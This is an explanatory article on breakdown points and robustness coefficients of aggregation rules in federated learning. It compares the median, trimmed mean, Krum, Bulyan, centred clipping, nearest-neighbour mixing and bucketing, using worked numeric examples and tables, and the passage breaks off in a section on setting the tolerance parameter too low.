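# Breakdown points of robust aggregation in federated learning

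## What is a breakdown point, and what does it mean in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. The owners, or *clients*, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. This suits data that are sensitive, scattered or costly to bring together, as Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*. Its weakness is that the server receives only what the clients send, not the records behind it. If some clients send nonsense, the shared model can get worse for everybody.

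Robust aggregation combines the clients' contributions in a way that limits the influence of bad ones. It works as long as the fraction of bad contributions is small enough, and the fraction at which it stops working is usually called the "breakdown point". However, papers use this term for several fractions, which need not be equal. The idea predates federated learning and comes from statistics, where the bad contributions were faulty measurements.

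### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the clients the model's current parameters, a vector θ that may have millions of entries. Each client takes a random batch of its own data, computes how changing the parameters would affect its error on that batch, and uploads the result. The server combines the uploads into a single vector and uses it to adjust the parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) writes this last step as θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αFₖ, where Fₖ is the combined vector of round k and α is the step size. The vector is subtracted because the clients in this version send gradients, which point in the direction in which the error rises fastest. In other versions, each client takes several training steps and sends the total change in its parameters. *Update* refers to both kinds of vector.

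The *aggregation rule* is the function that combines the updates of a round into one vector. The obvious choice is the average, which works well when the clients work correctly. The average of the clients' gradients is the gradient of their average loss, so a small step against it lowers that loss.

### Faulty clients and honest ones

A *faulty client* is a client whose updates may be wrong in any way. The fault can be accidental, as when a software error at one hospital confuses grams with milligrams and makes the hospital's updates a thousand times too large. It can also be deliberate, as when a participant who wants the shared model to fail sends updates computed from invented data. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) mentions sending such updates as a way to keep the other participants from learning a good classifier.

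The literature usually calls both "Byzantine", a term from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses it to cover software and hardware bugs, poisoned data and malicious participants, while *ProDiGy* (2025) keeps it for clients that disrupt training on purpose.

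The broad definition is useful because a guarantee that holds whatever the faulty clients send covers both accidents and sabotage, and nobody has to diagnose which occurred. But such a guarantee must also cover the worst case, which is severe in this literature. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, for instance, assumes that faulty clients know the whole system and act together, which a phone with a damaged memory chip would not do.

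A faulty client that sends no update is easy to handle in a synchronous system. Every working client answers within the round, so a missing update proves that something is wrong, and the server in the algorithm of Liu and colleagues removes that client and continues with a smaller group. Faulty updates that arrive on time and look plausible are harder to detect.

An *honest client* follows the protocol, whatever its data look like. If all honest clients draw their data independently from the same distribution, the data are *IID* (independent and identically distributed), and honest updates differ only because of random sampling. Real clients' data are seldom IID. A children's hospital and a geriatric clinic treat different diseases, so their updates may point in quite different directions even though both are correct. Such differences between honest clients' data distributions are called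 *data heterogeneity*. Because of them, a server cannot just discard every unusual update. Toso and colleagues describe the problem as separating honest disagreement from faults without knowing which clients are honest.

(Corrupted data blur the line somewhat. A clinic that mislabels its scans may follow the protocol to the letter, yet Toso and colleagues list corrupted data among the causes of faulty behaviour. Odd data alone do not make a client faulty.)

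Of the n clients, f are faulty, and the operator sets the aggregation rule to withstand f̂ faulty clients. The operator knows n and chooses f̂, but does not know f. Minimising the average loss of all n clients makes no sense when some of the losses are fictitious, so the goal is to minimise the average loss of the honest clients alone.

### The classical definition

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the term "break-down point" in his 1968 doctoral thesis and dropped the hyphen in Hampel (1971), *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalled why he had needed it. He had a method that used linear extrapolation to predict how a small amount of contamination shifts an estimate, and he wanted some indication of how far the extrapolation would hold. The simplest one he could think of was the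 distance to the nearest point at which the estimate goes to infinity. He credits Joseph Hodges, who wrote about the "tolerance of extreme values" in 1967, with a similar intuition.

Hampel's definition concerns the limit of ever larger samples. A server has a finite list of clients, and for that case the version of David Donoho and Peter Huber (1983) is more convenient. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, restate it roughly as follows. Take a sample x of n values and a rule T. Replace at most k of the values with anything at all, call the result y, and ask how far T(y) can lie from T(x). The finite-sample breakdown point of T at x is

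(1/n) · min { k : sup |T(x) − T(y)| = ∞ },

where the supremum runs over all the ways of replacing up to k values. In words, it is the smallest fraction of replacements that can carry the result as far away as one likes.

For example, suppose five clients each send one number, and the numbers are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their mean and median are both 1.0. Now suppose the clients fail one at a time, starting with the one that sent the lowest number, and each failed client sends 1000 instead.

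| Clients sending 1000 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 200.84 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 400.66 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 600.46 | 1000 |

A single failed client can ruin the mean. If it sends v instead of 1000, the mean is (4.2 + v)/5, which grows without bound as v does. The breakdown point of the mean is therefore 1/5 here and 1/n in general, which shrinks towards zero as clients join. With two failures, the median still lies within the range of the original numbers, whatever the failed clients send. With three, the faulty clients can set the median to any value, so its breakdown point is 3/5. This matches the general formula ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n in *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007), which approaches one half for large n.

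Some sources, such as the lecture slides *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023), instead define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad values that a rule tolerates, which is 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median of five values. If one source gives 2/5 and another gives 3/5, they are probably describing the same fact. The difference is negligible with thousands of clients but matters with five.

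Updates are vectors rather than single numbers, but the definition carries over if one measures distance in the ordinary Euclidean way. (The median carries over less neatly, since there is more than one way to extend it to vectors.)

### Why no rule withstands half

The median's breakdown point of one half is the highest that any translation-equivariant rule can have. Translation equivariance is the reasonable requirement that if every client's number goes up by the same amount, the output goes up by that amount too.

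Davies and Gather's argument can be illustrated with six clients whose values are 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, each occurring twice. Three clients fail, and each adds the same huge number λ to its value. The aggregation rule then outputs T. If we subtract λ from all six values, the output becomes T − λ by equivariance. The three raised values are now back where they started and the other three have dropped by λ, so this list is also the original sample with half of its values corrupted. A rule that withstood such corruption would have to keep both T and T − λ close to its original output, which is impossible for large λ.

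Without the condition, the limit no longer applies, but exceeding it does not make a rule useful. A rule that always outputs zero has a breakdown point of 1, since no client can move it, but it never trains a model. Davies and Gather also build a less trivial example, an estimator with a cut-off at ±n, which no amount of bad data can send to infinity and which still finds the right answer when it has enough good data. Similarly, if a server shortens every update to a fixed maximum length, the aggregate can never go arbitrarily far, but the model may still end up useless. A limit on what training as a whole can achieve would be more useful for federated learning.

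Liu and colleagues supply it without needing equivariance. In their setting, distributed optimisation, each client has a loss function and the server looks for the point that minimises the honest clients' total loss. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to finish within a distance ε of that point, and that there are two clients, one of them faulty. Client 1's loss is lowest at 0. Client 2 behaves exactly like a client whose loss has the same shape but is lowest at a point a little more than 2ε away.

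With ε = 1, that second point can be at 2.5. If client 1 is the honest one, the algorithm has to finish between −1 and 1. If client 2 is honest, it has to finish between 1.5 and 3.5. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so a deterministic algorithm returns the same answer in both, and no number lies in both intervals. A larger ε doesn't help, because the faulty client can pretend its minimum is further away. The same argument applies to two groups of n/2 clients each. Liu and colleagues conclude that for f ≥ n/2 no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within ε, however large ε is. Randomness helps little, because the intervals do not overlap, so a randomised algorithm misses the required interval with probability at least one half in at least one of the two cases.

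The proof applies to any aggregation rule, but it assumes that the server has only the clients' messages to work with. One half is an upper limit, and a given system's breakdown point may be lower. When honest clients disagree with one another, a smaller faulty group can be enough to cause breakdown, and Allouah and colleagues put the limit at 1/(2 + B²), where B describes how strongly the disagreement among honest gradients grows with the size of their average.

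### Three quantities under one name

The *breakdown point of a rule* is the smallest fraction of faulty updates that can push the rule's output arbitrarily far from the honest updates. It can be derived mathematically, without a model or a dataset. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) uses the term in this sense when it compares aggregation rules. In one of its examples, averaging the updates in pairs before applying a rule lowers the breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25 in the worst case. One faulty update spoils its whole pair, so a quarter of the clients can spoil half of the pairs.

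The *breakdown point of training* is the fraction of faulty clients at or above which no bound on the final model's error can hold in general. Allouah and colleagues measure that error as the gap between the honest clients' average loss at the final model and the lowest possible value of that loss. Their 1/(2 + B²) is a breakdown point of training. It depends on the honest clients' data, whereas the median's breakdown point is one half for any list of numbers. Training can fail even when the aggregation rule has not broken down, because the honest gradients almost cancel in the average near the best model. Their average is then so small that a moderate error in the aggregate can outweigh it.

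The breakdown point also depends on the assumptions. Toso and colleagues prove a convergence bound for federated regression that holds at any faulty fraction below one half. The bound requires a good enough aggregation rule, uncorrelated input features on the same scale, and plenty of fresh data from every client in every round. This result is consistent with the lower limit of Allouah and colleagues, which covers a wider class of problems, including harder ones.

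Finally, the *observed collapse point* is the faulty fraction at which accuracy falls sharply in a given experiment. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten honest clients that each held examples of only one digit. They added between one and nine faulty clients that sent their gradients with the sign reversed. All four robust rules they tested stopped converging once the faulty fraction passed one quarter, which happened when the fourth faulty client was added. Allouah and colleagues call this an "empirical breakdown point", so their paper uses "breakdown point" in two senses.

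A collapse point applies only to one dataset, one kind of fault, one set of rules and one length of training, so it is not a general guarantee. A rule that withstands 30% sign errors may well fail at 15% of a subtler fault. Conversely, a system beyond its theoretical breakdown point may still run well if its data are easier, or its faults milder, than the worst case. Collapse points and theoretical breakdown points also use different scales. The theoretical definitions concern unbounded error, while accuracy in classifying ten digits has a natural floor near 10%, the rate of random guessing, and the experimenter must decide how large a drop counts as a collapse.

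### Bounded is not the same as zero

Faulty clients can do damage even below the breakdown point. In the table, after two failures, the three honest clients hold 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with an average of 1.1. The faulty clients have moved the median to 1.2, which is 0.1 above the honest average and at the very edge of the honest range.

Close agreement among the honest updates limits the damage. This limit is usually expressed with a *robustness coefficient* κ, where the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the example, the squared distance is 0.01 and the variance is about 0.0067, so κ for the median with two faulty clients out of five must be at least 1.5. If all the honest updates were identical, the variance would be zero and the rule would have to return exactly their shared value.

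Liu and colleagues measured the leftover error in a small simulated regression with two parameters and six clients, one of them faulty. They tried two robust rules, one that drops the longest gradients and one that trims the extremes in each coordinate. When the faulty client reversed its gradient, training ended at distances of 0.024 and 0.017 from the honest optimum. When it sent very large random vectors, the distances were about 0.00005 and 0.0015. The random vectors did less harm, presumably because their size makes them easier to discard than a reversed gradient of ordinary size.

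A better rule can shrink this error but generally can't remove it. Exact recovery is possible only if the honest clients' losses are redundant, meaning that dropping some of those clients doesn't move the minimum. Liu and colleagues point out that noise breaks this redundancy in practice. Allouah and colleagues prove that if even one client is faulty and G, the part of the honest clients' disagreement that can persist at the best model, is above zero, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a certain positive amount.

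A separate question is how much contamination below the breakdown point is tolerable. Hampel's rule of thumb for classical estimators is that the shift in the estimate grows almost in proportion to the contamination up to about a quarter of the breakdown point, and roughly in proportion until a little beyond half of it. For a median, those fractions correspond to about 12% and 25% bad values. The rule applies to single estimates and may not hold for a model trained over thousands of rounds of aggregation.

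## How many faulty clients does each aggregation rule tolerate?

A plain average tolerates no faulty clients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same is true of any rule that adds up the updates using fixed weights, because any client with a nonzero weight can send an update large enough to outweigh all the others. A robust rule must therefore base an update's influence on how it compares with the other updates.

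Most well-known rules tolerate any number of faulty clients below half of the total, and a few need a larger honest majority. All of them can make sizeable errors even when the number of faulty clients is below their limit.

### Rules that sort each coordinate

With the *coordinate-wise median*, the server takes the median of the n clients' values separately for each entry of the update vector. The rule needs no f̂. Each entry has the breakdown point of an ordinary median, so with 20 clients the rule tolerates nine faulty ones, but ten can move any entry arbitrarily far.

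The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* also sorts the n values of each entry, but then drops the f̂ smallest and the f̂ largest and averages the remaining n − 2f̂. Later papers usually credit both rules to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). At f̂ = 0 the rule is the plain average, and with 20 clients and f̂ = 9 it averages the two middle values, which gives the median. It withstands up to f̂ faulty clients, and f̂ must be below n/2. If f̂ + 1 clients send huge values, one of these remains after trimming and can shift the average by any amount.

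Even when the number of faulty clients is within the limit, both rules fail in ways that are harder to notice. Trimming removes extreme values from honest and faulty clients alike. If a children's hospital has the largest honest value for some entry in every round, the trimmed mean may drop that value each time and keep a faulty value of ordinary size.

Sorting the entries separately can also produce an output that resembles no client's update. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In each position, one client sends 1 and two send 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't change. Averaging would instead give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

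### The geometric median

The *geometric median* keeps each update whole. It is the point y with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

GM(x₁, …, xₙ) = arg min over y of Σᵢ ‖y − xᵢ‖.

For the three updates above, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the average. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. It has no general formula, so servers approximate it step by step.

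Because the sum uses plain distances, each update in effect pulls on y equally hard, however far away it lies. With squared distances, the pull would grow with distance and y would settle at the average. If y were far from the honest updates, all n − f of them would pull it back in nearly the same direction. The f faulty updates could hold it there only if f were at least n/2, so the limit is again one half.

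*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that when f of n clients are faulty, the geometric median's distance from the mean of the honest updates is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the average distance of those updates from their mean. With 20 clients, this factor is 3 if five are faulty and 11 if nine are. So if fewer than half the clients are faulty, they cannot move the output arbitrarily far, but the bound allows them to move it well outside the honest cluster.

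### Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan

*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each client's update by summing its squared distances to its nearest neighbours among the other updates, then returns the lowest-scoring update unchanged. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) describes the original version as using the n − f̂ − 2 nearest neighbours and requiring n > 2f̂ + 2 for its guarantee.

If Krum is applied to the five numbers 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1000 with f̂ = 1, each score covers two neighbours. The numbers 1.0 and 1.1 each score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 each score 0.05, and 1000 scores almost two million. Krum returns 1.0 or 1.1, depending on how it breaks ties.

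With 20 clients, the original version tolerates up to eight faulty ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes the score to leave out only the f̂ farthest updates. This raises the limit to the largest f̂ below n/2, which is nine for 20 clients. The theoretical results below apply to this adapted version.

Krum keeps only one update, so its output has all the sampling noise and peculiarities of a single client's data. That client may also be faulty, since a faulty update that lies among the honest ones can have the lowest score. The protection disappears when half the clients are faulty. Suppose f̂ is 9 and a bad software release makes ten of 20 clients send the same wrong vector. In the adapted version, each score covers ten other updates. For the wrong vector, nine of these are exact copies, which add nothing to the score, and the tenth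 is the nearest honest update. An honest update has only nine honest neighbours, so its score must include the distance to at least one copy of the wrong vector, plus nine other distances. If the honest updates all differ, the wrong vector therefore has the lowest score.

*MultiKrum* reduces the first problem by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 1 it is Krum, and a common choice is m = n − f̂. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) note in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, from a series of empirical comparisons, that practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum to Krum. However, several faulty updates can enter the average together. If the actual number of faulty clients exceeds f̂, m = n − f̂ is larger than the number of honest clients, so the average must include at least one faulty update, however large.

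*Bulyan* adds a second filter. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the server first applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f̂ − 2 updates. It then computes their coordinate-wise median and averages the n − 4f̂ − 2 selected updates closest to this median.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f̂ + 3, so it tolerates faults in slightly less than a quarter of the clients. The limit is stricter because all f̂ faulty updates might pass the first filter. The median in the second step is then safe only if the selected group contains at least 2f̂ + 1 updates. The group has n − 2f̂ − 2 updates, so this condition is equivalent to n ≥ 4f̂ + 3. With 20 clients, Bulyan can handle four faulty ones, but it then selects ten updates and averages only two, so near its limit it has much of Krum's noise.

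### Centred clipping

*Centred clipping* shortens updates instead of sorting or selecting them. The server starts from a reference vector v, such as the previous aggregate. It computes each update's difference from v, shortens every difference longer than a radius τ to exactly τ, and adds the average of the results to v:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

One such step moves v by at most τ, even if every client is faulty. For a fixed τ and a single step, the classical breakdown point is therefore of little use for assessing this rule, as it is for a rule that limits the length of every update.

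The rule instead becomes biased, because it shortens a distant faulty update but never ignores it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* illustrates this with a server that happens to start exactly at the honest average. The honest clients' differences from that average cancel out but the faulty clients' do not, so the first step moves the server away from it. If a quarter of the clients are faulty and all pull in the same direction, the shift in that example is about 0.43 standard deviations of the honest updates. In a simulation with ten honest and nine faulty clients, the rule still settled at a biased point after 100 steps.

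The paper also claims to prove that centred clipping has a breakdown point of one half, a question the rule's inventors had left open. But the proof uses a clipping radius that depends on the average and variance of the honest clients' updates, which the server does not know, so the result is better read as a limit for an ideally tuned version of the rule.

| Rule | Condition | Most faulty clients among 20 |
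|---|---|---|
| Average | f = 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ f̂ < n/2 | 9 |
| Geometric median | f < n/2 | 9 |
| Krum, original | n > 2f + 2 | 8 |
| Krum and MultiKrum, adapted | f < n/2 | 9 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 4 |
| Centred clipping, ideal radius | f < n/2 | 9 |

With thousands of clients, the difference between the two versions of Krum becomes negligible. Bulyan's limit remains near a quarter.

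### How large can the error be before breakdown?

Five of the eight rows above have the same limit, so the limit is not much help in choosing between those rules. The robustness coefficient κ is more informative, because it bounds the error below the limit. Allouah and colleagues define it as follows. Let f < n/2. A rule F is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

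‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. The left side is the rule's squared error if S is the honest group, and the sum on the right, divided by |S|, is the variance of that group.

The inequality has to hold for every set S of n − f clients, because any of these sets could be the honest one. It also has to hold whatever the remaining f clients send.

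The coefficient carries over to training. Allouah and colleagues consider gradient descent in which each honest client computes its gradient on all its data, the honest gradients have variance at most G², and the honest clients' average loss is smooth with constant L. After T rounds with step size 1/L, the honest gradient at the returned model satisfies

‖∇ℒ(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(ℒ(θ₀) − ℒ*)/T.

Here ℒ is the honest clients' average loss, θ₀ the starting model and ℒ* the lowest possible loss. The second term shrinks as training goes on, while the first stays. Halving κ halves the error that the theorem leaves in place. If all the honest gradients are identical, G is zero and any finite κ is good enough. (In the wider setting of *Robust Distributed Learning*, where honest disagreement can grow with the average gradient at a rate B, the guarantee also needs κB² below 1.)

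### A floor that no rule can get under

No rule can make κ arbitrarily small. Allouah and colleagues prove this using only single numbers, with n − f clients sending 0 and f clients sending 1.

The n − f clients at 0 may be the honest ones. In that case their variance is zero, so an (f, κ)-robust rule has to output exactly 0.

Another possibility is that the honest group consists of the f clients at 1 and n − 2f of the clients at 0. This group also has n − f members, and the server receives the same numbers as before, so the output is still 0. But the honest average is now f/(n − f), which makes the squared error f²/(n − f)². The honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the error by the variance gives

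κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

If f were n/2 or more, an honest group could consist entirely of clients at 1. The output would then have to be both 0 and 1, so no finite κ exists.

If five of 20 clients are faulty, the second group has ten 0s and five 1s. Its average is 1/3 and its variance is 2/9. The squared error is 1/9, so κ must be at least (1/9)/(2/9) = 0.5.

The bound depends only on the fraction of clients that are faulty. It is 0.125 at 10%, 0.5 at 25%, 2 at 40%, 4.5 at 45% and 24.5 at 49%, and it grows without limit as the fraction approaches one half. So even the best possible rule has a very large worst-case error, relative to the honest variance, before the faulty fraction reaches 50%.

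### What the proven bounds say about each rule

Researchers have proved upper and lower bounds on κ for individual rules. The bounds in the table assume that the operator has set f̂ equal to f for rules that need f̂. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) shows that a rule can lose its guarantee if f̂ is below f. The table's last column gives the range of κ for n = 20 and f = 5.

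| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most | n = 20, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | f/(n − 2f) | – | at least 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | f/(n − 2f) | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| Coordinate-wise and geometric median | (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2), n even | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 1.5 to 9 |
| Krum, earlier bound | f/(n − 2f) | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 0.5 to 9 |
| Krum, newer bounds | (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2), n even | (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 1.5 to 8.7 |
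| MultiKrum, m = n − f | 4f/(n − 2f), n > 3f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | 2 to 5.8 |
| Centred clipping, ideal radius | f/(n − 2f) | 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))), δ = f/n | 0.5 to 7.5 |

Bulyan is missing because it would need 23 clients to withstand five faulty ones.

One rule is certain to be better than another in the worst case only if its upper bound lies below the other's lower bound. With five faulty clients among 20, no pair of rules in the table meets that test. The trimmed mean's upper bound is 4.5 and the median's is 9, but either rule's true coefficient may be much smaller than its proven upper bound. The table is consistent with a true coefficient of 4 for the trimmed mean and 2 for the median.

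The lower bounds come from examples. In the example Bareilles and colleagues use for Krum, nine clients send 1 and eleven send 0, and five of those sending 0 are faulty. Krum returns 0 because the clients sending 0 have more close neighbours. The honest clients send nine 1s and six 0s, so their average is 0.6 and their variance is 0.24. Krum's squared error is therefore 0.36, which is 1.5 times the variance. The median of all twenty values is also 0, so the same example gives a lower bound of 1.5 for both medians.

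The bias of centred clipping seems less serious when compared with the limits on other rules. When distant faulty updates all pull in the same direction and the radius is ideal, the paper's formula gives a squared error of f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance. Every rule has at least this much error in some case. Dropping distant updates altogether, as the paper proposes, avoids the error here, but such a rule still has at least as much error in some other case.

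### An optimal coefficient, and how tight "tight" is

A rule that satisfies (f, κ)-robustness with κ = 2 also satisfies it with κ = 100, so two papers can give different values of κ for the same rule without contradicting each other. To get a single value, Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest κ that works. Equivalently, κ* is the supremum of the squared error divided by the honest variance, over all possible updates and all possible honest groups. The ratio in any valid example is therefore a lower bound on κ*, and any κ proven to work in general is an upper bound.

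They then bound κ* for MultiKrum and present this as the first proof that the rule is robust, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already proved in 2022 that an adapted MultiKrum keeps its error within a fixed multiple of the largest distance between two honest updates. This also implies a finite κ, though the simplest conversion gives one that grows with the number of honest clients. The 2026 proof adds a bound in terms of the variance, with a constant that depends only on the proportions f/n and m/n.

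The lower bound on MultiKrum's κ* comes from an example in which it keeps faulty clients and drops honest ones. Suppose five clients send −1, ten send 0 and five send a number just below 1. With m = 15, MultiKrum keeps the clients at 0 and those just below 1, because the clients just below 1 have slightly lower scores than those at −1. Its output is about 1/3. If the honest clients are those at −1 and 0, their average is −1/3. The squared error is then about 4/9, twice the honest clients' variance of 2/9, so κ* is at least 2.

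For MultiKrum, the upper bound falls as m grows, though when few clients are faulty it starts to fall only once m reaches about 17% of n. This agrees with the empirical preference for MultiKrum over Krum but doesn't prove that MultiKrum is better, because the ranges the bounds allow for the two rules can overlap. With 100 clients, ten of them faulty, the bounds put κ* between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with m = 90.

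The upper bound is not tight either. If no client is faulty and m = n, MultiKrum is the plain average and has no error, but the formula gives 1.

Bareilles and colleagues also argue that earlier bounds thought to be tight are loose. They are right about Krum, but the improvement is small. The earlier proof has a free parameter α and yields the factor 2(1 + α) + 1 + 1/α. Setting α = 1 gives 6, while the best choice, α = 1/√2, gives (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83. This lowers the bound for 20 clients from 9 to 8.7. The new result does not contradict Allouah and colleagues, who had explained in their appendix that they meant tight in order of magnitude. The gap between 1.5 and 8.7 is more serious, and nobody has closed it. κ* is also unknown for the trimmed mean and the two medians.

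### Where the bounds do separate the rules

The comparison is clearer when few clients are faulty. With ten faulty clients out of 1,000, the trimmed mean's κ is at most 0.062, while the example with 0s and 1s gives a κ of at least 1.016 for the medians and Krum. Because the first figure is an upper bound and the second a lower bound, the worst-case squared error of the medians and Krum is at least 16 times that of the trimmed mean at the same honest variance.

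The medians do badly here because they don't estimate the honest average. If 499 honest clients send 1 and 501 send 0, the median is 0 but the average is 0.499. For the case without faulty clients, Chen and colleagues list a coefficient of 1 for the geometric median and, with 20 clients, 9/11 (about 0.82) for the coordinate-wise median.

Allouah and colleagues prove that if at least one client is faulty, the coefficient κ for the medians and Krum never drops below 1/3, however many honest clients there are. But the trimmed mean's κ shrinks towards zero as the fraction of faulty clients does.

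### Mixing updates with their nearest neighbours

A server can also process the updates before it applies a robust rule. *Nearest-neighbour mixing* (NNM), which Allouah and colleagues introduced, replaces each update with the average of its n − f̂ nearest updates, counting the update itself. The server then applies the rule to the n averages. This is meant to bring the honest updates closer together, since a robust rule's error is proportional to their variance.

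This helps even though faulty updates can enter the averages, because their number and distance are limited. If f̂ = f, an honest client's neighbourhood and the honest group each have n − f members. Two groups of this size among n clients can differ in at most f members, so the neighbourhood leaves out at most f honest updates. The updates that replace them are no farther from the client's own update than the ones left out. A very distant faulty update therefore enters no honest client's average.

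From this, Allouah and colleagues derive that the variance of the honest averages, plus the squared distance by which mixing shifts their overall mean, is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original honest variance. A rule with coefficient κ then has, after NNM, a coefficient of at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

Nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) makes the error of the medians and Krum shrink with the fraction of faulty clients, as the lower bound for all rules does. These rules still tolerate any faulty fraction below one half. With 1,000 clients, ten of them faulty, NNM lowers the upper bound on the median's error from about 4.1 to 0.41.

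The formula stops being useful when a larger fraction of clients is faulty. With five faulty clients among 20, it raises the median's bound from 9 to 26.7. The paper on the truncated-quadratic loss notes that the bound improves only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is less than 1/9 for every κ. Results like this are often called "order-optimal", meaning that the bound has the same form as the floor, though the numbers may be far apart. For Krum with NNM, for example, Chen and colleagues give an upper bound of 56f/(n − 2f), which is 56 times the floor.

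### Averaging in groups

*Bucketing* is an older way to reduce the variance and requires less computation. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposed it for clients with different data. The server randomly divides the updates into groups of s, averages each group, and passes the averages to a robust rule. If a children's hospital and a geriatric clinic are paired, their average is less unusual than either update alone. On average, grouping divides the variance among honest clients' updates by roughly s.

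Grouping clients lowers the breakdown point. When n clients are split into groups of s, f faulty clients can spoil f of the n/s groups, so a breakdown point of one half falls to 1/(2s), or 0.25 for pairs.

This worst case is not rare. With 20 clients in ten random pairs, it takes at least five faulty clients to spoil half of the pairs. Five are enough if they all land in different pairs, which has about a 52% chance of happening in each round.

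Below this limit, whether pairing helps depends on how many clients are faulty. If pairing halves the honest variance and we count only the error of the rule itself, the upper bound on the median's squared error falls from about 4.5 to 2.5 times the original variance with one faulty client among 20. With four faulty clients, the bound rises from about 7 to 18 times the original variance, because four of the median's ten inputs can now be bad.

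Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence for aggregation rules with bucketing on heterogeneous data. Allouah and colleagues object that this guarantee holds only on average over the random grouping, and that an unlucky grouping can give much worse results.

### The same limit, different results

Allouah and colleagues compared both steps on MNIST, using 17 clients, four of them faulty. They divided the digits very unevenly among the clients, tried five kinds of fault and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows each combination's accuracy under the fault that reduced it most. Without faulty clients, accuracy was 98%.

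| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

These figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because they record each run's best result at any point in training. NNM helped every rule, even though 4/17 is more than twice the fraction at which its bound stops improving, so the bound evidently leaves out much of NNM's practical benefit. Bucketing helped three rules and hurt the geometric median, but it did better than NNM under some individual faults. For example, when the faulty clients reversed the sign of their updates, the geometric median reached 91% with bucketing and 86% with NNM.

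All four rules have a nominal limit of one half, or eight faulty clients out of 17. With four faulty clients, Krum was the only rule that did no better than random guessing, and the geometric median was the only one that kept more than half of its accuracy. The proven bounds on κ would not have predicted which rule did best. In this setting, κ is at most 3.9 for the trimmed mean and 8.3 for the geometric median, yet the geometric median was about 30 percentage points more accurate.

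## Why can a rule fail below one half even when clients' data are alike?

The limit of one half applies to the updates that a rule combines in a single step, and for rules such as the trimmed mean it also depends on f̂. A single aggregation can therefore contain more faulty updates than the rule can handle, even when well under half of all clients are faulty and all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. This can happen because the operator set f̂ too low, because a round happened to include too many of the faulty clients, or because the clients train without a server and receive updates from too few honest neighbours.

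### Setting f̂ too low

Suppose ten clients each send one number. The server uses a trimmed mean with f̂ = 2, so it drops the two lowest and two highest numbers and averages the other six. Seven honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and three faulty clients send 1000. The server drops 0.7 and 0.8 at the bottom, but at the top it drops only two of the three 1000s. Its output is

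(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2 + 1.3 + 1000)/6 ≈ 167.6.

If the faulty clients send v instead of 1000, the output is (5.5 + v)/6, which grows without bound as v increases, so the rule's breakdown point at this setting is 3/10. With f̂ = 3, the output would have been 1.15.

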